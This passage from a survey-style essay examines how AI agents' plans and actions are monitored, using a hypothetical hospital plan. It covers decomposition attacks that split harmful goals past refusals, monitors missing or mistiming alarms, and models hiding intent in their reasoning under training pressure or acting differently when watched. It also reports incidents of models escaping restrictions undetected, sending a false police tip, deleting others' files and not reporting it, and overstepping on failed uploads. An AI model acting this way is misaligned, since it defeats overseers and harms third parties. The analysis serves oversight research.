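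A harder version of the benchmark hid the harmful parts among benign subgoals by separating them with unrelated harmless work. This lengthened the average harmful trajectory from about 30 messages to 42. On Gemma 4, recall fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points. This is encouraging, but 42 messages is still short compared with a plan of 200 steps.

### Why most mistimed alarms are early

When the harm came in parts, most monitors caught 78% to 96% of the harmful trajectories, but even the best monitor timed its first alarm correctly in only half of them. Nearly all the mistimed alarms were early. Alarms came late in at most 3% of harmful trajectories for any monitor whose early and late alarms Pramod and colleagues reported separately.

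Of 21 early alarms examined, 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message or collecting information about a target. Two concerned steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one had no basis. The labels are uncertain. A language model decided where each window opened, and when a second model repeated the task on 40 trajectories, the two chose the same message in 27.

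For catastrophic steps, early alarms are a much smaller problem than late ones, because a manager who gets an alarm during preparation can ask a question and let the work continue. The low timing scores therefore make these monitors look worse than they would be for this purpose. However, the researchers chose each threshold on the same harmless trajectories they used for scoring. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the share of well-timed alarms for harm in parts fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

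### When a user divides the goal and when the planner does

The last row of the table shows a monitor from Chen, Joshi and colleagues' *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). As Pramod and colleagues describe it, this monitor reads all the user's requests so far and the tool results, but not the agent's replies. It then estimates the probability that the requests have a harmful aim.

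Chen, Joshi and colleagues found that monitors work better when they read messages cumulatively than when they judge one message at a time. Pramod and colleagues found the same with their own monitors on all nine models they compared, with AUC gains of 0.03 to 0.09. Their harmful requests came from the earlier study's collection, so they replicated the finding with new monitors but not new tasks.

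*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested whether agents themselves notice a harmful task when it is split into parts. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, file storage and chat. Seven agents received each task first as a whole and then in parts, and the researchers cleared the conversation between parts. Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the divided ones. Safety filters that saw one part at a time rated about 97% of the parts harmless.

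The results from Kothamasu and colleagues show that an agent's refusals are no substitute for a monitor that can read the whole sequence. If a hospital agent carries out step 158 with no memory of step 41, it has no reason to refuse. Kothamasu and colleagues did not test such a monitor, so their results don't show that it would fail.

In both benchmarks, a user divides the harmful goal into steps for an agent to carry out, but in plan screening the planner divides it. In either case, a monitor should read the record from the beginning and judge each action against it. A monitor of the hospital plan has an advantage because the approved plan lists the steps to come, whereas someone monitoring a user's requests has to guess where they lead.

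The results transfer less well to accidents. Most of the harmful goals in these tests are deliberate wrongs such as fraud and theft, which a language model can recognise by their aim. Nobody at the hospital wants to hurt a patient, so a monitor would have to work out how the actions affect the ward rather than look for bad intentions.

They also transfer poorly to a planner that intends harm. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that good performance on their benchmark does not show how well a monitor would work against an adversary who deliberately tries to evade it.

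A planner may also give the maintenance, computing and buildings work to three different agents. If each agent has its own monitor, each monitor covers at most one of the three dangerous steps. Pramod and colleagues suggest monitoring the coordinating agent, whose trajectory contains every assignment.

### Predicting a violation

The monitors described so far judge what an agent is doing or has done, whereas SafetyDrift (Dhodapkar and Pishori) estimates whether a violation is likely within the next few steps. It assigns each point in a run one of five risk levels, based on the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. For example, an agent that has only read sensitive data is at the "mild" level. If it then irreversibly sends something outside the organisation, it moves to "violated" and stays there.

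The system models these levels as a *Markov chain*, in which the chance of moving to each level depends only on the present one. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the chances from 2,375 steps of an agent's work:

| Level now | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 0% | 74% | 13% | Under 1% | 13% |
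| Elevated | 0% | 0% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 7% |

Suppose the agent is at the mild level. It violates on the next step with probability 0.13. It could also stay at mild and violate on the step after that, or move to elevated and violate from there. The chance of a violation within two steps is therefore

0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.235.

Over five steps, the chance rises to about 46%. The monitor raises an alarm when this figure passes a threshold, and looking up the figure takes almost no time.

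In the test, the monitor used a separate table for each of four kinds of task. It caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and its false alarm rate was 11.8%. Only 34 of the 72 test runs were free of violations, so the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 27%. The monitor looks at which tools the agent uses, not what it sends, so an agent that removed all personal details before emailing a summary could still count as a violator.

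A more serious doubt is how much the chain contributes. Across the study's 357 runs, the agent committed a violation in every communication task and in 80% of data-handling tasks, but in only 3% to 4% of technical ones. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without reading any steps, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8% recall) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (an 11.7% false alarm rate). These rates are practically the same as the monitor's. Knowing the kind of task may therefore account for most of the monitor's success, although the simple rule could not indicate how close a violation was.

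For the hospital, the levels could be the number of safeguards still working. They would need to go up as well as down, because a generator comes back into use after servicing, whereas an agent that has read a confidential file cannot undo that. Estimating the probabilities is the larger difficulty, because Dhodapkar and Pishori had 186 violations to learn from and no hospital will have a comparable record of catastrophes.

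### What counts as on time

SafetyDrift counts an alarm 3.7 steps before a violation as a success, but *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, would count it as a failure. StepShield marks the first step at which a coding agent goes beyond its task in a harmful way, and gives credit for an alarm at that step or up to three steps later. It treats any earlier alarm as a false alarm, even if the run later turns harmful.

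Their strictness exposes monitors that are right by accident. A set of 847 text patterns flagged 86% of the harmful runs, but only 23% of its alarms on harmful runs fell in the credited period, about what random timing would achieve. The patterns also flagged 77.8% of harmless runs. A language-model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, flagged 95.4% of harmful runs and 5.6% of harmless ones, and 89% of its alarms on harmful runs were on time.

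Combining the patterns with the judge worked worse than using the judge alone. When patterns were used to decide the cases that looked clear and only uncertain ones went to the judge, recall fell to 75.9% and the false alarm rate rose to 44.4%. A hospital that uses fixed rules for exact limits shouldn't also use them to choose which suspicious-looking steps to send to a better monitor.

The three-step grace period doesn't suit catastrophic harm. If the agent's first harmful action is to cut power to a hospital ward, an alarm three steps later comes too late to prevent the outage.

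*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that fits better, in which the period starts at the first visible sign of risk and ends at the last step where stopping the agent still prevents the harm. Before each action, the monitor can let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it. Training rewards letting the agent continue until the first sign appears. From then until the agent is about to break a rule, asking earns the highest reward. At the last step where the harm is preventable, only stopping earns a reward. In the hospital example, the monitor might ask which alarm step 158 refers to, and stop the electrician only if it is the ward's last one.

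The smaller of two StepSafe monitors first intervened at the last preventable step, or one step before it, in 59.1% of unsafe runs. It intervened earlier in 19.5% and too late or never in 21.3%. Across five test sets with 4,033 trajectories, the larger version failed to act in time on 21.7% of unsafe runs and flagged 25.2% of safe ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no special training for the task, did better on both, at 18.0% and 17.5%. An older monitor, ShieldAgent, failed to act in time on only 4.7% of unsafe runs but flagged 65.3% of safe ones.

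### What should follow an alarm

The simplest response is to block the action. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check each tool call before the agent makes it. The training data included pairs of runs that were identical up to one decision, where one agent acted safely and the other did not. In two test environments with planted instructions, the monitor cut the share of successful attacks by 77.3%, while the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by 2.8 percentage points.

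*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) instead sends the monitor's objection back to the agent and lets it try again. This reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average, and agents facing planted instructions completed about 10% more of their legitimate work. Feedback suits the hospital plan, because an agent that learns the ward will have no alarm that week can choose another week. But repeated attempts select for actions that the monitor misses, as they do with human reviewers. The managers should therefore see every objection as well as the version that passed.

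### False alarms at realistic base rates

The next table applies the monitors' published rates to two assumed base rates, including the 1 in 10,000 used earlier. The monitors were evaluated on different test sets, so the table does not rank them.

| Monitor | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | False alarms per harmful run caught, if 1 run in 100 is harmful | If 1 run in 10,000 is harmful |
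|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative action monitor (Pramod and colleagues, harm in parts) | 94.3% | Up to 10% | 10 | 1,060 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge (Felicia and colleagues) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 6 | 590 |
| StepSafe, larger version (Gu and colleagues) | 78.3%, in time | 25.2% | 32 | 3,200 |
| SafetyDrift (Dhodapkar and Pishori) | 94.7% | 11.8% | 12 | 1,250 |

Felicia and colleagues assume that 8.1% of runs are harmful and calculate that about 60% of their judge's alarms would be correct. That share would fall below 0.2% if only 1 in 10,000 runs were harmful.

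Raising the threshold doesn't always reduce false alarms enough. Pramod and colleagues' monitors give scores from 1 to 10, so if 5% of harmless trajectories score 10, even the highest threshold will flag that 5%. They tested three main monitors on two threats using Gemma 4, and in five of the six cases no threshold brought the false alarm rate down to 2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better in a smaller sample, where setting the threshold at the top score caught 55% of the harmful trajectories and flagged none of the roughly 130 harmless ones. With so few harmless cases, its true false alarm rate could still be about 2%.

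Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on the harm it would prevent. If a person needs ten minutes to dismiss a false alarm, 590 of them take about 98 hours. A hospital might reasonably spend that time to prevent several deaths, but not to catch a bad laundry contract. It could reduce the work by having the monitor interrupt only before steps that someone couldn't quickly reverse, and log its other alarms for later. Those steps would have to include any that take a safeguard out of use, even for a day, or the monitor would not interrupt the generator servicing.

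## Evidence on whether a written plan shows what the planner will do

A hospital that has to dismiss hundreds of false alarms for every real one would rather rely on the plan it approved, but it can do that only if the plan shows what the planner will do. The plan's wording may permit several different actions, or the planner may depart from the plan once work starts. The planner's stated reasons for a step may also differ from what led it to choose that step, which matters most if the planner intends harm.

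### One line of the plan, read in two ways

Step 96 of the hospital plan is "move the patient records to a cheaper data centre". Two technicians could both carry out this step as written, with very different results. One would copy the records to the new centre, check the copy, switch the wards over and only then close the old centre, and staff would hardly notice. The other would shut the old system down on Monday, transfer the records and start the new system on Friday, leaving the wards without records in between.

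The managers who approved step 96 probably pictured the first version. But the planner's goal is to cut costs, and the second version is cheaper because the hospital never pays for two data centres at once.

A few vague steps are enough to make a plan very uncertain. If ten of the 200 steps have two plausible readings each, the same text describes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different plans, and a reviewer who pictures one version has considered only one of them. If a disaster requires the worse reading of three particular steps, 128 of the 1,024 plans lead to it.

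Reviewers can often just add the condition that matters, such as "with every ward able to open the records throughout", rather than translate the plan into a formal language. That rules out the Monday-to-Friday version without telling the technicians how to do their job. For irreversible steps, the managers could also ask two or three people to write down exactly what they would do. If the answers differ, the step needs rewriting.

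### How often agents keep to their own plans

Many agents receive their plan as text and then choose each action in response to what they have just seen, so nothing holds them to it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often three language models carried out plans they had written themselves. A run counted as keeping to the plan if the agent completed every step that could be checked, in the stated order. Extra actions in between did not count against it. The ranges below cover the three models:

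| Tasks | Plans of 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench) | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because some of the groups with long plans contain few runs, and even people find it hard to judge whether an agent followed a plan. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two human annotators agreed at only 0.35, and the automatic checker agreed with them about as well. But the decline with length appears in all four sets of tasks, and it is roughly what one would expect. By the same arithmetic as for false alarms on single steps, a planner that carried out each step as stated 99% of the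 time would complete all 200 steps as stated in about 13% of runs, or 82% if the rate per step were 99.9%.

Most departures from a plan are presumably harmless, and some are improvements, as when the agent in He and colleagues' experiment made up for a flawed plan for paying a bill. But nobody has reviewed them. An agent that skips a step can also appear to have finished the work. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes an AI judge that compares a trajectory with the plan step by step and counts a missing step as a failure even if the final answer is good. In one of the paper's examples, a search agent answered without completing the investigation its latest plan called for. A hospital agent that skipped "confirm that the new alarm works" could similarly report the job as done.

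### Habits that override the plan

Some departures from a written plan come from training. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs in which a coding agent, using one of four language models, received a plan for fixing a software bug. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and check the fix. The researchers varied this plan by removing, adding or reordering phases.

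The agents often followed the routine they had learned instead of the plan. When the plan left out reproducing the bug, two of the models still did it in many runs. When the plan moved that phase to after the fix, one model, Devstral-small, kept doing it before the fix. Three of the four models tended to skip the phase when the plan included it. On a harder set of bugs that the models were less likely to have seen in training, compliance with the plan fell by 13% on average.

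Deleting a phase from the plan did not reliably stop agents from carrying it out, which is worrying for a reviewer. If the hospital's managers strike out step 158, an agent that has learned to retire old equipment during renovations may retire the alarm anyway. The managers should therefore also withdraw the agent's permission to book that work. Reminding the agent of the plan is a weaker remedy. Repeating the plan every five steps made DeepSeek-V3 follow it more closely but barely changed how closely the other three models did, although all four fixed more bugs.

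These results come from older models fixing bugs, and overriding the plan was sometimes sensible. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction phase on easy bugs and follow the plan more closely on hard ones. Liu and colleagues also found cases that an agent solved only without the standard plan. When it followed the plan, it wrote a bad test and then repeatedly tried to satisfy it.

### Holding an agent to the approved plan

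Software can prevent an agent from reordering the steps of a plan by giving it one step at a time. Oota and colleagues tested several such programs. The one closest to what a reviewer needs writes the whole plan in advance and allows no changes. Its success rate was higher than that of agents with an unenforced plan in nine of the 12 combinations of model and task set, equal in one and lower in two. Some of the differences are small, but the results give little reason to think that enforcement makes agents much worse at their work.

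The most successful program in several of the tests draws up a few plans, carries out each one separately and keeps the best result. It is unsuitable for a hospital because nobody can do this with real generators.

Enforcing the order of steps also doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the plan. In the household tasks, agents with a fixed plan completed it within their action limit only 54% to 73% of the time, and 30% to 41% of the time with nested plans of 10 to 13 steps. A safe plan can be dangerous if the agent carries out only part of it. For example, the agent could take the generators out of use and stop before the step that returns them, even though every action it took was in the approved plan. A reviewer should ask what state the hospital would be in if work stopped after each irreversible or risky step.

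How good a plan looks also predicts its outcome poorly. An AI judge scored the household plans from 0 to 3 for how well they suited the task, and the correlation between a plan's score and its success never exceeded 0.181, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in outcomes. Average scores were mostly well above 2, so the test included few plans that looked bad and can't show much about them. The judge also rated usefulness, not danger. Still, reviewers have little reason to assume that a well-made plan will go as written.

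### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer or act, and reviewers can read it along with the plan. In it, the planner might write that it chose the storm week because the contractor was free, but that may not be the real reason.

Researchers can test whether a planner's written reasoning reveals what drove its choice by changing one detail of the request and checking how the choice and the explanation change. Suppose they ask a planner 100 times to schedule generator servicing, and it picks the storm week 5 times. They then add a discount for that week and ask another 100 times, and it picks the storm week 45 times. The discount must account for about 40 of those choices. If the reasoning mentions the discount in only 10 cases, a reviewer who relied on it would have learned the real cause in about a quarter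 of those 40 cases.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues evaluate OpenAI's models with tests of this type, which they call intervention tests. They also use process tests, which measure whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning how a model reached its answer, and outcome-property tests, which measure whether it can tell that the result has some property, such as being harmful. In another test design, researchers edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the model may not be relying much on the written reasoning to reach its answer.

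Scoring the text itself takes less work. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model rate the text's legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These scores would reveal reasoning that had become garbled or very short, but not a planner that wrote a clear and complete argument for the storm week even though it had chosen that week for some other reason. The summaries in the MONA loan experiment were misleading in the same way.

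### Why hard tasks may force reasoning into the open

Reasoning text can be useful without being a full account of a model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for reading it, and has some forty co-authors from competing AI companies, universities and the UK government.

Their main argument rests on how a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, handles information. For each word fragment it writes, a Transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. Information computed near the top can return to the bottom only when the model reads the words it has already written. A long calculation in which each step depends on the last must therefore pass through the text, much as a person doing long division needs paper. Models also learn from human writing, so by default people can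 understand the text they produce.

If the most severe harms require long reasoning, a model could not plan them without writing some of that reasoning down. Korbak and colleagues call this the *necessity* to think out loud. They distinguish it from a *propensity*, where a model could do the task silently but tends to write its thoughts down. Models have written things like "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving, but it is unclear how often they needed to write their reasoning down to do so. A propensity could disappear once models have a reason to hide their thoughts.

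Korbak and colleagues acknowledge limits to the argument that some of the reasoning must appear in writing. The part that appears could be harmless. Some dangerous actions require little thought, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. New designs might also let models reason at length in internal states that nobody can read. They recommend reading reasoning text as one of several layers of protection, and warn that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety when the model didn't need to write anything down.

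When a catastrophic step is an accident, there is no bad intent to find, but the text may show what the planner assumed. For example, a planner might write "I'll assume the wards have other alarms". That sentence would help the hospital more than the wording of step 158, because somebody can check whether the assumption is true.

### What happens when training penalises bad thoughts

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that having a less capable language model read a stronger model's reasoning exposed misbehaviour more effectively than watching its actions alone. But when they penalised the stronger model for what its reasoning revealed, it learned to hide its intent and went on misbehaving, much as Yudkowsky's warning about training against a detector of bad thoughts would suggest.

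Training a planner against a monitor can increase the number of harmful plans that go undetected, even if it reduces the number produced. Suppose a planner produces 100 harmful plans, and a monitor that reads its reasoning flags 80 of them. After training against the monitor, the planner produces only 50, but the monitor flags only 5. The number that go undetected has risen from 20 to 45. The developer would see alarms fall from 80 to 5 and might conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

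When a planner learns from its reviewer's verdicts and the reviewer reads its reasoning, an approval rewards reasoning that looked acceptable, whatever the planner was doing. Hiding the reasoning from the people who grade the plans removes this direct pressure, but Korbak and colleagues describe indirect ones. The same model writes the reasoning and the plan, so training that makes plans look good can also make the reasoning look good. If developers use the reasoning to find and fix faults in their training tasks, later models' reasoning may still reveal less.

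Developers can accidentally grade a model's reasoning during training. OpenAI discovered that it had done this with some models, investigated, and concluded that the effect on monitoring was unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

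Even so, Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that correcting a model's reasoning through training could make the model substantially safer, and that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of visibility in return. The developer would need another way to confirm the improvement, since the reasoning could no longer serve as independent evidence. A hospital can still stop and question a plan when it finds a suspicious passage. The risk of hidden reasoning is another reason to have the second reviewer suggested earlier, whose verdicts are not used to train the planner.

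### The AI Security Institute's 2026 reports

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before release. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts and concludes that the conditions current oversight depends on are likely to weaken unless somebody intervenes. It identifies more than twenty ways this could happen. Taylor's (2026) summary describes reasoning text as the most informative signal available to monitors, and watching actions alone as a minimum that works where harmful actions are obvious.

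In May, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* described existing techniques as working largely well on the models of the time. OpenAI had found in March that models' reasoning was still generally easy to monitor. The experts disagreed about whether designs that reason silently would become dominant and whether monitoring actions would be enough to prevent harm.

By December, AISI had measurements showing that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 reported the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

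The evidence that matters most to Korbak and colleagues' argument concerns how much a model can do without writing anything down. AISI asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. The hardest problems that earlier models solved would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. These times are estimates, and scheduling is a different task from mathematics. But a capable person could probably arrange three jobs in the same week in less than 40 minutes, so a planner that intended harm might no longer need to write out its reasoning.

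Models have also become better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so its results don't show how often models do it unprompted. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this trend and the improvement in silent reasoning to ordinary progress. Better basic training and some design changes improve silent reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over what the reasoning contains. OpenAI expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent, though it calls the measures of both abilities imperfect.

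Monitoring actions alone has also become less effective. In AISI's least protected simulated environment, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped its restrictions without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The rate for earlier models was under 15%. The model refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complicated actions. A newer model, identified only by the code name DERWENT, had a rate of 32%.

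Developers' own tests give similar results. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. However, when some agents that OpenAI used internally tried to tamper with records of their own work, their reasoning still showed what they were doing.

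Some models also behave differently when they suspect that someone is watching. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew about a monitor. A hospital that tested its monitor in an obvious trial could therefore misjudge how much it would learn from the reasoning in ordinary work.

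AISI still regards monitoring as useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that these trends will reverse by themselves. The hospital's three steps are easy to hide because each looks like routine work, and combining them takes little reasoning. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue, as it would be if a planner had combined the steps on purpose. The managers would be safer relying on records the planner doesn't write, such as the contractor's bookings and a daily count of working safeguards.

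## Records from AI agents in use

People and monitors already review large numbers of actions by AI agents outside experiments. Most published records concern coding, because agents were still rare in other kinds of work in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The records also come mainly from the companies that sell the agents, which have an interest in showing that their safeguards work.

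### What users approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully users review. Their settings are better evidence of how much they check. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a request, and many of these rules are so broad that the agent could run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

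Users are much stricter with plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. One likely reason is that a plan needs one decision, whereas a long job can produce dozens of permission requests. The high rejection rate is encouraging for plan screening, but users may reject a plan because they wanted the work done differently. Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous plans users catch.

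Experience changes how people supervise an agent. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports figures from an Anthropic study published that February. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude work without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and those with at least 750 did so in over 40%. But interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to 9% among experienced users. Experienced users seem to approve fewer actions individually and rely more on stopping the agent when something looks wrong. This works poorly for an irreversible step, because they have to notice it before the agent finishes it, whereas they can fix a badly written function later.

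Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked in a coding environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they had no code of their own to lose, so people might be more careful at work. However, a clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than three harmless-looking steps in the same week.

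### An automatic check in the user's place

Anthropic responded by letting another AI model make most of these decisions. In *auto mode*, the model checks each risky action before it runs and blocks anything that looks destructive or goes beyond what the user authorised. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment.

Adding a human reviewer would have helped very little. The model missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If either the model or the testers could stop a command, together they would have caught 89.6%. The testers were less likely to refuse the commands the model missed than the ones it caught.

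The check does worse on the kinds of mistake agents make in practice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes testing an earlier version of the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. It missed 17%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. At that rate, a harmless run of 200 actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block, if the errors were independent. This is tolerable because a blocked agent receives the reason and tries another way, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

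In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks for a tidy set of changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The problem would be worse for the hospital, because its managers really did approve steps 41, 96 and 158, so a check for whether each step was authorised would let all three through.

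Anthropic's records from ordinary use also favour auto mode, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A language model also graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems in use.

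### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI runs a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand's coverage of the company's March 2026 account, the system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories in its first five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. None triggered the highest level, which is for rare and serious cases such as an agent carrying out a coherent scheme of its own.

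The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This result is weaker than it sounds, because employees report what they notice, and those cases are probably also the easiest for a monitor to detect.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a more elaborate system. Its layers are, in order, probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, AI agents that investigate, and people who respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic.

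Recorded incidents are also useful for comparing reviewing models. A hospital that switched to a cheaper reviewing model could get far fewer alerts and wrongly conclude that the planner was behaving well. To tell whether the new model was missing problems, it would have to run both models on the same recorded incidents. But the records include only incidents that somebody found, and if the monitor itself found many of them, the test would overestimate how well it detects others.

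Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outside testers with deep access found weaknesses in the version of these systems in place up to 21 July.

### A false tip to the police

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) disclosed several cases in which Claude took actions on real websites or servers that it should not have taken. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world effects.

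Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports a case that began on 18 July. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, which had a form for sending tips to the police. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

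The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic published its report on 9 October. The police said the tip took two months to detect and report, and called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

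Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. The model chose the page at random and made up the task when it got there, so nobody reviewing the plan beforehand could have found a step about a homicide. A reviewer could still have found the gap in the instructions. Someone who asked what the worst possible page might be would probably have thought of forms that reach real people. The false statement would have been easier to catch with a check before each action, because it was already in the form.

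### Deleted branches and a blocked upload

Ordinary coding agents have also caused damage that is hard to undo. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case where an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, separate lines of work that a software team keeps on a shared server. In the version Anthropic gives as an example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to select the old ones and deleted every match. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

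Plan review could well have caught this deletion. The request was vague, as "clean up my workspace" was in LPS-Bench, but the agent had settled the details before it deleted anything. A plan would have shown the user the misunderstanding if it had listed each branch and its location on the shared server, but not if it had only repeated "clean up old branches". The reviewer should therefore ask for the exact list before any deletion, even if the agent has to check the server first.

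An agent can also improvise when a step fails. In another case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped it. The plan would presumably have named only the internal drive, and a reviewer would have been right to approve it. The reviewer could have asked what the agent would do if the upload failed, but a plan with 200 steps can fail in far more ways than anyone can list. A standing rule against publishing internal material would cover this case and many others.

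### How much misconduct varies between models

How much misconduct reviewers have to deal with depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety and security, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results of 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of them, in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

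The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column is a calculation for a hypothetical monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, the rates used earlier for plans.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Share of the monitor's flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 43% |
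| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 80% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 89% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 96% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 99% |

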